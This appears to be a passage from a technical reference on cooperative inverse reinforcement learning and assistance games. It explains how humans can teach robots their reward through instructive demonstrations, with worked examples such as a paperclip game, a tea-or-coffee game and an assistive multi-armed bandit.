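Instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures. On the last two, the advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take this to mean that 3 features are easier to teach. In one example, the expert goes straight to the highest reward and stays there, so the robot learns where the maximum is but little else. The instructive demonstration visits both areas of high reward, and the robot's estimate is much closer to the truth.

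A follow-up experiment varied how optimal the robot expected the human to be, and regret was lowest when the robot expected a moderate amount of noise. A robot that expects purely random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. If it expects perfect behaviour, the human cannot show which reward is hers, because many different rewards have the same best trajectory.

The simulated human in these experiments knew θ and followed a rule designed around the robot's algorithm, with η tuned in advance. The results therefore measure how much a capable teacher could gain, but not whether people would teach this way.

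### Solving larger games

The instructive rule improves the human's policy while the robot's algorithm stays the same, but finding the best pair of policies means solving the coordinator's problem from the previous section. The coordinator has a huge number of possible actions because it must choose a rule that gives the human an action for every possible θ, and there are |Aᴴ| to the power |Θ| such rules. Even if θ in the paperclip game could take only the eleven values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, there would be 3¹¹ = 177,147 rules for the human's single move.

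Malik and colleagues found a way to avoid searching through these rules. Their method changes the Bellman update, the step in which a planning algorithm calculates the value of acting now from the values it has already calculated for later. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the game and considers one robot plan σ at a time. A plan consists of an action aᴿ and a follow-up plan v(aᴴ) for each action the human might take. Once the plan is fixed, a human who knows θ can calculate the value of each of her own actions, so the algorithm can do it for her:

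Qᴴ(s, aᴴ, σ) = Σ_s′ T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′) · α_v(aᴴ)(s′)

In this formula, s includes both the state of the world and θ, and α_v(aᴴ)(s′) is the value of the follow-up plan from the next state s′. The algorithm assumes that she takes her best action, which gives the value of the whole plan:

α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ · max over aᴴ of Qᴴ(s, aᴴ, σ)

With the robot plan from the table above and θ = 0.49, the human's three choices in the paperclip game give totals of 46.92 for two staples, 51 for one of each and 45.08 for two paperclips. The algorithm records the highest total, 51, and moves on to the next value of θ. The robot has 27 plans, since it can respond to each of three demonstrations in three ways. With eleven values of θ, the algorithm calculates 27 × 11 × 3 = 891 totals and never has to list the human's 177,147 rules. Malik and colleagues prove that the change still gives an optimal policy and cuts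 the time and memory for each step by a factor of |Aᴴ| to the power |Θ|.

The method requires the human to know θ because it takes a separate maximum for each θ. If she could not tell θ = 0.4 from θ = 0.6, she would have to take the same action in both cases, but separate maxima would allow her to take different ones. If she has a fixed estimate of θ, the algorithm can instead take a maximum for each possible estimate. If she is still learning, it would need a separate maximum for each history of experience she might have had.

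Malik and colleagues also allow for a human who is not perfectly rational by replacing the maximum with an average over her actions, weighted by how likely she is to take each one. In a common version, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β · Qᴴ), where a higher β means fewer errors. She can make mistakes, but the values Qᴴ that guide her are still computed from the true θ.

The new method was much faster in a cooking game in which the robot doesn't know which recipe the human wants. With two ingredients and three possible recipes, the standard method took about 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds. With four or more recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved a game with six recipes in 0.31 seconds.

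The solutions to the cooking game also include teaching that an expert demonstration would never contain. In one case, the human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and both need bread and meat. If she wants soup, she prepares tomatoes, which the sandwich doesn't need. If she wants a sandwich, she does nothing for a turn. Waiting makes no progress on the sandwich, but the robot can infer that she wants one because she would have prepared tomatoes for soup. Across the games compared, the optimal pair always made the right meal, whereas a pair in which the human ignored the robot's need to learn failed up to half the time.

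The value of teaching also depends on how reliably the human acts. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) describes a noisily optimal human and a robot cooking one of four recipes together. When the human made few errors (β = 5), the pair cooked the right recipe 97% of the time if she taught and the robot expected her to, and 46% of the time with expert demonstrations. When she made many errors (β = 1), the figures were 29% and 24%.

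### What the newest solvers assume

Three solvers from 2025 and 2026 either handle games that earlier methods could not or provide new guarantees. All three still assume that the human knows θ.

AssistanceZero, from Laidlaw and colleagues, handles by far the largest game of the three, the house-building game from the first section. It trains a neural network to predict the goal and the human's next action, then uses these predictions to search for good robot actions. The human's policy is fixed during training, so the method finds the robot's best response to a given human and doesn't calculate the human's best demonstration. In the formal model, the human's choices depend only on the state and θ, so she cannot adjust her teaching to what the robot already believes. The human models that the researchers trained could also use the history of play. They were based on 18 recorded building sessions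 with five people, who could see the goal as a transparent blueprint. The best models combined imitation of these people with planning towards the known goal.

With one such model, the robot built about 26% of the house and reduced the human's building actions from 245 to 179. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They rated the robot's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For instance, after they had broken one or two wrong blocks, it removed several more. Such a correction is an informative demonstration even if the person only meant to fix the wall.

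Lazarski and Fisac calculate what the human should demonstrate. Their algorithm starts with a human who ignores the robot and a robot that expects such a human but sometimes makes errors. It then finds the human's best response to that robot, and the robot's best response to that human. In their block-building game, each correctly placed block scores 1 and each wrong one loses 1. In the case from the first section, the robot gives the human's shape a probability of 1/4 before she moves. If the robot's noise parameter is 1 and she wants her shape, placing the block at the side is worth about 0.80 to her and placing it on top about −0.24. If she wanted the rival shape, the side would be worth about 1.20 and the top about 1.76. She should therefore choose the side for her shape and the top for the rival, and a robot that expects this knows her goal after one move.

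Lazarski and Fisac prove that one such round of reasoning is enough in what they call action-separable games, where every goal leads the human to a different action and she loses no reward by signalling her goal. The paperclip game isn't action-separable, because many values of θ lead to the same action and making one of each means giving up some immediate reward. Their proof therefore doesn't cover games in which the human must weigh the reward she loses now against what the robot learns.

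In the repeated game of *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, the human's preference can change from round to round, but she always knows the current one. As in the Bellman update of Malik and colleagues, her best action follows from her preference once the assistant's policy is fixed, so the algorithm only has to search over policies for the assistant. Even so, its guarantee is relative to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The paper proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about computational complexity is false.

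### Whether people teach this way

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, report two online experiments on how people's behaviour changes when they want someone to learn from it. (The work itself dates from about 2016.) Their model of a teacher begins with an observer who infers the reward from a path, on the assumption that the person is simply doing the task. The teacher then favours paths that lead this observer to the correct reward:

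P(path | reward) ∝ P(observer infers reward | path)^α

With a higher α, the teacher chooses the most informative paths more consistently. Unlike a human in CIRL, this teacher doesn't weigh the learner's progress against her own reward.

In the first experiment, 59 participants moved around a grid with three possible goals. The researchers told one group where the reward was and paid a bonus for reaching it. They told the other group to show a partner where it was and paid a bonus based on how well the partner then did. For two of the goals, some routes make the destination clear earlier than others. Participants showing a partner took one of these clearer routes on an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those only doing the task. They did so even though reaching the goal was enough to reveal its location.

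The second experiment is closer to teaching a reward parameter. Fifty-eight participants crossed a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or lost the participant 2 points per tile. The researchers told participants which colours were safe, so the participants were fully informed in the CIRL sense. Those in the showing group knew that a partner would have to apply what the partner learned to a different grid. They visited a wider variety of coloured tiles and often stayed on safe coloured tiles when they could have used plain white ones. They also returned to squares they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for people just doing the task. Going back and forth between two safe colours wastes steps, but it shows clearly that neither colour is dangerous.

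Ho and colleagues then gave the recorded paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm that assumes the person is only doing the task. Overall, the algorithm recovered the true rewards more accurately from showing than from doing, so people's natural way of teaching helped a learner that had no model of teaching.

The experiment doesn't show that people will give up reward to teach. Participants lost no points for extra steps on safe tiles, and the two groups won about the same number of points. A participant in the paperclip game at θ = 0.49 would have to accept a small loss and work out that it was worthwhile.

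Malik and colleagues ran a very preliminary study with an actual learner. Twelve participants, ten of whom had a technical background, cooked with two virtual robots. One robot had learned to expect teaching and the other to expect ordinary expert behaviour, and the participants knew which was which. Across all the games, the robot that expected teaching did only marginally better (p = 0.08), but it did significantly better in the hardest games, which had five recipes. Ten of the twelve participants preferred it. Many participants said they had behaved similarly with both robots, and one said she chose ingredients "to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible" with either robot. This suggests that people may teach a robot even when they know it doesn't expect teaching, although twelve participants are too few to be sure.

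### Agreeing on what a demonstration means

An optimal pair of policies works like a code, and a game can have several codes that work. A person and a robot who have just met have had no chance to agree on which one to use. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a human who can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Pressing the blue button for the blue object seems natural, but pressing it for the red object works equally well if both players expect it.

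The paperclip game also has a reversed code, in which two paperclips mean "make staples" and two staples mean "make paperclips". If both players use it, their average reward is about 68.28, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. If the human uses the ordinary code while the robot uses the reversed one, their average reward is only about 24.80, which is less than the roughly 51.5 they would get if the robot ignored her demonstration.

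But the instructive demonstration in the paperclip game doesn't need an agreement between the human and the robot. The human calculated it as a best response to a robot that expects an expert, and the robot's responses didn't change when she began to teach. She only has to predict what such a robot will conclude from her behaviour. The navigation experiment worked the same way, with a robot that ran a standard algorithm throughout.

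Expert behaviour can also help the players choose among codes. People who have to coordinate without talking tend to settle on whatever option stands out, which economists call a focal point. Lazarski and Fisac's method uses the behaviour of a human who ignores the robot as the focal point. Both players start their reasoning from it, so they can arrive at the same code independently. The human must still reason roughly as the robot's designer expected.

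*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives algorithms that let a human and an assistant learn a code over repeated rounds. Over T rounds, their total shortfall against the 63% standard grows roughly as T^(3/4). If they agree beforehand on how sequences of her actions stand for policies of the assistant, it grows roughly as √T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average shortfall per round after 10,000 rounds is 0.1 without the agreement and 0.01 with it. However, the assistant in this model sees the reward after every round, so it can detect when it has misread her. The robot in CIRL doesn't see the rewards, so it could not correct a misreading in this way.

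The objection is therefore strongest against signals that mean little to a robot that doesn't know the code, such as waiting a turn to ask for a sandwich. In a cooking game with four recipes, Malik and colleagues paired a human who taught optimally with robots that did not expect teaching. The pair always made the right recipe when the robot expected a perfectly rational human, but only 75% of the time when it expected a noisy one. A person who doesn't know how a robot will interpret her actions is safer with a demonstration that an ordinary observer would also understand, such as preparing an ingredient that only her recipe needs.

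## Computing the best demonstration when the human has only a fixed estimate

Suppose the human in the paperclip game doesn't know θ but has estimated it by trying both products a few times. She will get no more evidence before the robot finishes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't analyse this case, so the calculations below were derived from their game for this reference.

The human's best demonstration is easy to find. She takes the mean of her belief about θ and demonstrates as though that mean were the true value. It is harder to work out how the robot should interpret her demonstration and how much reward is lost because she doesn't know θ.

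### Why only the mean matters

Let x be the evidence she received before the game, and let m = E[θ | x] be the mean of her belief. The derivation requires a reward that is linear in θ, meaning that it has the form

R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) = c(s, aᴴ, aᴿ) + θ · φ(s, aᴴ, aᴿ)

The paperclip game qualifies, because p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q, which equals q + θ(p − q). The proof takes three steps:

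1. Given x, nothing that happens in the game carries further information about θ. The world's transitions don't depend on θ, neither player sees the rewards, and the players' actions depend only on x and the history. Her mean therefore stays at m.
2. Because the reward is linear, its expected value at any step, given x and the history, is c + m · φ. That is R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; m).
3. Adding up the discounted steps and averaging over x, every pair of policies earns the same on average as it would if the reward parameter were m.

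Two sets of evidence with the same mean give the same expected rewards, so she can ignore everything about x except m. The game is then an ordinary CIRL game with m in place of θ and the distribution of m in place of the prior. (If the starting state carries information about θ, it counts as part of x.)

During deployment, the robot should still act on the mean of its belief about θ, which equals the mean of its belief about m. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that an agent uncertain about the reward function should maximise the average of the possible reward functions.

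### What a few trials are worth

Suppose each taste trial favours paperclips with probability θ and staples with probability 1 − θ. Before any trials, every value of θ is equally likely. If k of her n trials favoured paperclips, the mean of her belief is

m = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

and the n + 1 possible values of k are equally likely. The robot knows n but not k.

The human compares the same three totals as a fully informed human, with her estimate m in place of θ: 92(1 − m) for two staples, 51 for one of each and 92m for two paperclips. Her thresholds therefore stay at 41/92 and 51/92. The robot's responses also stay the same. For any number of trials, the values of m at which she makes two staples average 1/3 or less, well below the 4/9 at which the robot would stop making only staples.

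| Trials | Possible values of m | Total for each value | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 51 | 51 |
| 1 | 1/3, 2/3 | 61.33, 61.33 | 61.33 |
| 2 | 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 | 69, 51, 69 | 63 |
| 3 | 1/5, 2/5, 3/5, 4/5 | 73.6, 55.2, 55.2, 73.6 | 64.4 |
| 10 | 1/12, 2/12, … 11/12 | from 51 to 84.33 | 67.36 |
| Knows θ | anything from 0 to 1 | from 51 to 92 | 69.27 |

Full knowledge is worth 18.27 more than no knowledge, and the first trial provides 10.33 of that. The second trial adds 1.67 and the third 1.4.

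The kind of evidence can matter more than the amount. If she learned only whether θ was above or below 1/2, her mean would be 3/4 or 1/4, and the pair would earn 69. That is more than they would earn if she had ten taste trials, and as much as a fully informed human earns with expert demonstrations.

A poorly informed human also has less reason to sacrifice anything for teaching. With eight trials or fewer, the only value of m between the thresholds is 1/2, where one of each is worth as much to her as any other choice. She first has to give up immediate reward to give the instructive demonstration at nine trials, when m can be 5/11. Two staples are then worth 1.09 to her, while one of each is worth 1. Making one of each is still better overall, with a total of 51 compared with 50.18 for two staples.

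### More evidence and Blackwell's theorem

The averages in the table rise with every trial, as we would expect from a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains the theorem in terms of garblings. Signal B is a garbling of signal A if someone could produce B from A by adding noise or throwing part of A away. Two taste trials are a garbling of three, since she could forget the last one. According to the theorem, A is at least as useful as B in every decision problem, whatever the prior, if and only if B is a garbling of A.

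In the paperclip game, another trial never lowers the pair's average total. The total at a given m is the largest of 92(1 − m), 51 and 92m, so it is a convex function of m that falls, stays flat and then rises. Another trial spreads out the possible values of m without changing their average, and spreading out the inputs of a convex function never lowers its average output. *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (2026) proves the corresponding comparison for problems with two possible states, where a more informative signal spreads beliefs more widely without changing their mean.

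More evidence has no value when no result would lead to a better decision, as with a second observation of the same signal in an exercise in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*. The same happens in the paperclip game if neither player can make some of each product. The average total is then 61.33 after either one or two trials. The second trial either confirms the first result or produces a tie, and in a tie both remaining choices are equally good. In the full game, the second trial is worth 1.67 because the players can respond to a tie by making some of each product.

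A designer might prefer to specify the distribution of m directly instead of describing trials, but not every distribution is possible. *Feasible Search Behavior* (2026) explains Blackwell's result that a distribution of estimates can arise from some evidence exactly when it is a mean-preserving contraction of the prior, meaning that spreading each estimate out around its own value can recover the prior. With a uniform prior, for example, her estimate cannot be 0.1 half the time and 0.9 the other half, because those estimates are 0.4 away from 0.5, while the true θ is only 0.25 away on average.

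Blackwell's theorem is about a single decision-maker and can fail in games. *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) gives an example with two opposing teams in which more information leaves every player worse off. In CIRL, more evidence can't lower the payoff of the best pair of policies, because the human could always ignore it. That best pair is also an equilibrium. *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures* (2021) notes that when players share one payoff, the best equilibrium payoff equals the highest payoff they could achieve.

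But the human has to take the robot into account. Suppose she starts at m = 1/2 and makes one of each product, and she and the robot earn a total of 51. Weak evidence then moves her mean to 0.49 or 0.51. If she responds with an expert demonstration, she makes two of whichever product she now slightly prefers, the robot makes 90 more of it, and the total falls to 46.92.

### Liking both equally and not knowing

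A person who has used both products for years and knows that θ = 1/2 has the same estimate, m = 1/2, as a person who has never tried either. Both make one of each product. The robot then makes 50 of each, for an expected total reward of 51. It would do the same if it could tell the two people apart. When no further evidence will arrive, not knowing which person it is working with therefore doesn't lower the expected reward.

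Wrongly assuming that the human knows θ can lose a lot of reward if a taste trial is available before the demonstration. The trial is useless to a person who knows that θ = 1/2, but it raises the expected total from 51 to 61.33 for a person who has tried neither product, so it is worth giving up as much as 10.33 in reward to have it. A robot that assumes she knows θ will value the trial at zero and will not offer it, however little reward it would take up. Her demonstration will not correct the robot, because one of each is exactly what it expects from someone with θ = 1/2.

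A robot that allows for both possibilities does better, even if it cannot tell which kind of person it is serving. If half the people it serves are truly indifferent and half have tried nothing, giving everyone a trial is worth up to about 5.17 per person. Letting people decide for themselves is better still, because they usually know whether they have tried something.

The robot can go wrong even without a trial on offer if the human cannot show that she values staples and paperclips equally. Suppose she could make only two staples or two paperclips, while the robot kept all three of its options. With m = 1/2, she would have to choose arbitrarily. A robot expecting an expert would then make 90 of whatever she picked, for a total of 46 instead of 51.

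Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study forced choices of this kind, partly because language models are commonly trained on human judgements of which of two answers is better, where the person must pick one. They prove that someone forced to choose between options she cannot compare will look irrational to the robot, because she may choose differently when she sees the same pair again. They solve this by dropping the assumption that she can rank every pair. That would stop the robot from mistaking a missing preference for carelessness, but the robot would still have to find out whether a trial would give her a preference.

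### Reading too much into a demonstration

With the robot's original three options, it hardly matters whether the robot knows how little evidence the human has. After one trial that favoured staples, m is 1/3 and she makes two staples. A robot that thinks she knows θ concludes that θ is between 0 and 41/92, with a mean of about 0.223. That mean is too low, but the best response is 90 staples whether the robot uses 0.223 or 1/3.

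The mistake starts to matter when the robot can hedge. Give it two more options: 15 paperclips and 84 staples, or 84 paperclips and 15 staples. At a mean of m, the first of these is worth 84 − 69m, which beats 90 staples when m is above 2/7, or about 0.286. The two estimates of θ now lead to different actions:

| Robot's assumption | Its mean for θ | Robot makes | True expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
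| She has had one trial | 0.333 | 15 paperclips and 84 staples | 61 |
| She knows θ | 0.223 | 90 staples | 60 |

In this example, the robot still interprets the human's choice using the original thresholds, which assume that the human knows θ. These thresholds remain an equilibrium with the larger set of options, but no longer the best one. If the human does know θ, the pair can earn about 69.50 instead of 69.27 by using one of each to request the mostly-staples hedge.

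The robot is overconfident. It has ruled out every θ above 41/92, but after a single trial that favoured staples there is still a 31% chance that θ is in that range. If θ is 0.8, 90 staples are worth only 18 to her, while the hedge is worth 28.8. The average loss is only 1 because the robot acts once. If it repeated its choice ten times without learning anything more, the average loss would be 10.

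Assuming that every human is poorly informed doesn't solve the problem. If the human knows θ and makes two staples, a robot that hedges earns about 1.32 less reward on average than one that makes 90 staples. After seeing her demonstration, the robot should make 90 staples only if the probability that she knows θ, rather than having had one trial, is above about 43%.

### Where the reduction fails

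A problem has certainty equivalence if the decision-maker can replace an unknown quantity with its mean. In the best-known case, from control theory, the controller of a linear system with quadratic costs and additive noise can treat its best estimate of the state as exact. The paperclip game has the same property because its reward is linear in θ.

The mean of the human's belief about θ can also be enough to determine her best choice when the reward is not linear in θ. In an example from *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, an agent chooses a number a and loses (a − θ)². If her belief has mean m, her expected loss is (a − m)² plus the variance of her belief. She can't affect the variance, so she should choose a = m. But if the loss is (aθ − 1)², the best choice also depends on the variance. She should choose m / (m² + variance), which is closer to zero than the 1/m she would choose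 if she were sure that θ = m, so her uncertainty makes her more cautious.

A similar problem arises in the paperclip game if each paperclip is worth θ² and each staple 1 − θ². Someone who knows that θ = 1/2 and someone who thinks θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 both have m = 1/2. The first values a paperclip at 1/4 and wants 90 staples. The second values a paperclip at 1/2 on average and is better off with 50 of each. Here the designer can repair the model by using θ² as the reward parameter, since the reward is linear in θ². In general, the designer can repair it by tracking the human's average reward for every outcome, which may take far more than one number.

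The robot's private evidence causes a different problem. Suppose the robot has seen one taste trial that the human doesn't know about, and it favoured paperclips. She makes one of each. If she knows that θ = 1/2, the robot should disregard the trial and make 50 of each. If she has tried nothing, the trial raises the mean of θ to 2/3, and the robot should make 90 paperclips, which have an expected value of 60, compared with 50 for making 50 of each. The robot needs to know how much evidence her estimate rests on, and m doesn't include that information. If both players had seen the trial before the game, they could have included it in the prior.

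Evidence that arrives later has the same effect. Suppose two people both have m = 1/2, one after no trials and the other after ten that split evenly. Another trial is worth 10.33 to the first person. It is worth nothing to the second, because it would move her m only to 6/13 or 7/13. Both values are between the thresholds, so she would make one of each whatever the result.

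## Computing the best demonstration when the human is still learning the reward

In the paperclip game with taste trials, the human got all her evidence before she moved. If she keeps getting evidence during the game, each player's actions affect what she learns about her own reward. For example, the coffee drinker can find out whether she likes espresso from a cup the robot makes her, and the robot may be able to infer how it tasted to her from what she chooses the next morning.

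### A game in which neither player knows θ

In Chan's cooperative reinforcement learning game, neither player observes θ and only the human sees the rewards. The reward may be random, so one good cup need not settle whether she likes espresso. Her policy takes past rewards as an input in place of θ:

πᴴ : [Aᴴ × Aᴿ × S × ℝ]* → Aᴴ

Here ℝ stands for the reward at each past step. The robot's policy has the same form as in CIRL.

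In the repeated game in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, the human knows her preference, so she can work out what any pair of actions would have earned. In Chan's game, she finds out only what the actions taken earned, and the robot can learn about the reward only from her behaviour.

The POMDP reduction of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues fails here because the human's private list of rewards grows at every step, and Chan restores it by limiting her memory to a set of states, Φ. At each step, a rule δ takes her memory state and her latest reward, and gives her next action and her new memory state:

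δ : Φ × ℝ → Aᴴ × Φ

Each hidden state of the POMDP now consists of the world state, θ and the human's memory state, so there are |S| · |Θ| · |Φ| hidden states. Chan proves that, with her memory limited in this way, a pair of policies can achieve a given total reward in the game if and only if that total is achievable in the POMDP.

### Tea or coffee

Chan illustrates the game with a human who drinks either tea or coffee every morning. If θ = 1, tea is worth 1 to her and coffee 0, and if θ = 0, the values are reversed. The human and the robot consider the two cases equally likely. Each morning, the robot makes tea, makes coffee or leaves the choice to her. Making a drink herself reduces her reward by 0.1. She learns θ from a single drink of either kind.

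Her memory needs only three states: she has tasted nothing, she knows she likes tea, or she knows she likes coffee. As in the espresso example, serving her a first drink doesn't change the robot's belief about θ, but it means her next choice will reveal θ.

Chan's experiments last 15 days. The thesis gives the rules and some daily averages, and the totals below are arithmetic from those rules.

| Robot's policy | Day 1 | Day 2 | Each later day | Total |
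|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watches once, then copies her first choice | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.4 |
| Never helps | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 13.0 |
| Serves one drink, watches once, then serves her favourite | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 14.4 |
| Watches once, then serves her favourite (she knows θ from the start) | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 14.9 |

If she knew θ, the robot's best policy would be to copy her first choice, but here that choice is a guess. A robot that copies it has a one-half chance of serving her the wrong drink for two weeks, and she would be much better off without the robot.

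No pair of policies can average more than 14.4 when she starts without knowing θ. On the first day, neither player can do better than guess. The robot can learn her taste only by letting her make a drink after she has tasted something, which lowers the reward by 0.1. After that, it can serve the right drink every day. Her initial ignorance reduces the pair's average by only 0.5, the value of half a good cup, because one drink is enough for her to learn her taste and the robot knows that she needs it.

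In this game, she has nothing to demonstrate on the first day, and from the second day her best demonstration is to make the drink she likes.

Chan also considers a human who explores too little. This human starts with such low expectations of both drinks that she sticks with whichever she has first, even if she doesn't enjoy it. If she were left alone for 15 days, her total reward would average 6.0. A robot that serves her each drink once, watches her choose and then serves her favourite raises the total to 13.9. Another human identifies her favourite after one drink but makes it only 80% of the time. The robot is 80% sure of her taste after one observation and 94% sure after two that agree, so it watches for longer before taking over. The neural network Chan trained to act as the robot learned all three responses.

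Even in this tiny game, the coordinator would have 46,656 rules to choose from if the human records only whether she enjoyed the last drink. Each rule covers six situations (three memory states times two outcomes) and, in each one, selects one of two drinks and one of three new memory states, which gives 6⁶ rules. If her policy is fixed and known, the robot chooses among only three actions each day. Chan considers this the more practical problem because assuming that people coordinate perfectly with a robot would be unrealistic. A designer can still look for the best demonstration by comparing several policies for the human, each with the robot's best response to it.

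### The assistive bandit

Real cups vary, so one taste rarely settles the matter. In a bandit, a player repeatedly chooses among N options, called arms, and each arm pays a random reward with an unknown mean. Regret is the reward lost compared with always pulling the best arm. Chan and colleagues (2019) turned this standard problem into a game for a human and a robot, the assistive multi-armed bandit. At the start, the game draws θ, which fixes how each arm pays. Each round then has three steps:

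1. The human suggests an arm, based on the arms pulled so far and the rewards she received.
2. The robot sees her suggestion and pulls an arm, which may be a different one. It can use all of her suggestions and all of the past pulls, but no rewards.
3. The human sees which arm the robot pulled and receives the reward.

A fully informed human is easy to help in this game, even if she makes random errors. The robot can pull whichever arm she has suggested most often, and Chan and colleagues prove that its total expected regret then stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts. If there are two arms with means of 0.8 and 0.4, and she suggests the better one 90% of the time, their formula gives a limit of 1. In an ordinary bandit, where the player starts without knowing the means, regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

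Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can help a human who is still learning her reward converge on the best arm, even though only she sees the rewards. The proof requires only that she suggest the arm with the best average record so far more often than any other. "Converge" here means that the average regret per round falls to zero.

The robot decides in advance which rounds to use for exploring and which arm to pull in each, whatever the human suggests. In every other round, it pulls the arm she has suggested most often so far. It must keep exploring every arm forever, but in an ever smaller share of the rounds. For example, with two arms, the robot could explore in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, alternating between the arms. It would then explore in 1% of the first 10,000 rounds and 0.1% of the first million.

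Because she sees the reward from every pull, her record for each arm approaches its true mean, and the best arm eventually has the best record. She then suggests it most often, and it overtakes the others in the robot's count. The exploring rounds make up for her failure to try other arms, and the count smooths out her random errors. Convergence is a modest standard, though, because on the schedule above, deliberate pulls of the worse arm grow with the square root of the number of rounds, much faster than the logarithmic growth that the best bandit algorithms achieve.

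### Win, stay; lose, shift

A much better result is possible with a human whose own strategy is much worse. Suppose each pull gives a reward of 1 or 0. A human who follows "win-stay-lose-shift" remembers only the last round. She suggests the arm the robot just pulled if the reward was 1, and a random other arm if it was 0.

On her own, the human never settles on one arm, because she forgets her past experience and so doesn't improve with more of it. If the two arms pay off 80% and 40% of the time, she leaves the better arm after 20% of pulls and the worse arm after 60%. In the long run, she spends a quarter of her time on the worse arm and earns an average of 0.1 less per round than if she always pulled the better arm, or about 100 less over 1,000 rounds.

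But a robot that knows her strategy can work out every reward from her suggestions, as in this example with three arms:

| Round | She suggests | What the robot learns | Robot pulls | Reward, which only she sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | Nothing yet | C | 1 |
| 2 | C | C paid in round 1 | A | 0 |
| 3 | B | A did not pay in round 2 | C | 1 |
| 4 | C | C paid in round 3 | B | 0 |

In round 3, she suggests B although she knows nothing about it. The robot infers only that A gave no reward, and it goes back to C instead of following her suggestion.

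Before each pull, the robot therefore knows the result of every earlier pull, so it has the same information as a player of an ordinary bandit. It can run any bandit algorithm, including the best one. Chan and colleagues conclude that for every such bandit there is a robot that, together with this human, achieves the lowest regret possible in the ordinary game, even though she supplies only observations and lacks the robot's memory and judgement.

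Chan and colleagues tested this in simulated games of 50 rounds with four arms, each with a probability of paying drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Always pulling the best arm would earn 40 on average. With a trained robot, the win-stay-lose-shift human had an average regret of 3.5. The best strategy they tested without a robot had a regret of 3.2. It uses the Gittins index, a score for each arm that includes the value of learning more about it. They attribute the gap to their training method, which finds only approximately optimal robots.

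This method trains a neural network on simulated games. The program generates the rewards, so it can use them to improve the network. But the network receives only the human's suggestions and its own pulls as input.

Robots trained the same way, each for one strategy, helped the other learning humans less. Assistance added 3.75 to the total reward of the win-stay-lose-shift human. It added 2.13 for a human who picks the arm with the best record 90% of the time and a random arm otherwise, and 0.60 for one who uses Thompson sampling, which chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best. For the human who uses the Gittins index, assistance reduced the total by 0.71. A robot that copied her would not have reduced the total, so the loss partly reflects imperfect training.

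### How much her choices must reveal

How well a human learns on her own is therefore a poor guide to how well she does with a robot. Chan and colleagues show that the pair's success depends on the mutual information between her suggestions and the identity of the best arm. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one quantity reveals about another. Picking out one of four equally likely arms takes 2 bits. If the robot is to pull a wrong arm at round t with a probability of at most f, her suggestions up to that round must satisfy

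I(best arm; her suggestions) ≥ (1 − f) · log₂ N − 1

With 1,024 arms and an error rate of 10%, her suggestions must carry at least 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 bits. With four arms the minimum is 0.8 bits, and with two it is zero, so the bound is of little use for small problems. The bound is also only a necessary condition, so a robot may need more information than this minimum.

Her suggestions can't reveal more about the best arm than her experience has taught her, so the same minimum applies to the mutual information between her suggestions and her experience of the arms. The robot therefore has to sample the arms often enough for her suggestions to be informative, and can't just keep pulling whichever arm looks best so far.

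Chan and colleagues simulated a range of strategies and measured how much the first five suggestions revealed about the best arm. The more they revealed, the lower the pair's regret, with a correlation of −0.82. Less random strategies were generally easier to assist. A person playing alone may need some randomness to try new arms, but a robot that decides what to pull can try new arms itself, and her random suggestions then mostly obscure what she has learned. The correlation comes from a small number of artificial strategies, so it doesn't show how much real people's choices would reveal.

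### Reporting experience instead of a preference

The robot in the assistive bandit can never have more information than a player of the ordinary bandit, so the pair's regret can't be lower than the lowest achievable in the ordinary game. When rewards are 0 or 1, the win-stay-lose-shift human and her robot achieve that minimum, so her strategy is a best demonstration for this game.

Win-stay-lose-shift is a best demonstration because the robot can learn from each suggestion which reward the human just received. Chan and colleagues point out that a human who always suggested one arm after a reward of 1 and another after a reward of 0 would do just as well, although her suggestions would make no sense as choices. The robot would have to know that code, as in the button example of Fisac and colleagues. Staying after a win is safer, since even an observer who had never heard of the strategy would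 probably take a repeated suggestion as a good sign about the arm.

A human who always suggests her current favourite arm changes her suggestion only when another arm's record overtakes the favourite's. If arm A has given a reward in nine of ten pulls and then fails once, she still prefers A and suggests it again, so the robot doesn't find out about the failure. A win-stay-lose-shift human reveals every result, because she repeats an arm after a success and switches after a failure.

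By suggesting a favourite, she can also convey more certainty than she has. Suppose she starts out considering every probability of paying equally likely for each arm, then pulls each arm once, and A pays but B doesn't. A is now her favourite, but there is still a one in six chance that B is better. If she settles on A and suggests it in every later round, the robot receives the same demonstration as it would from someone who had known both arms for years. Her later suggestions would give the robot no new information, even if A began to fail.

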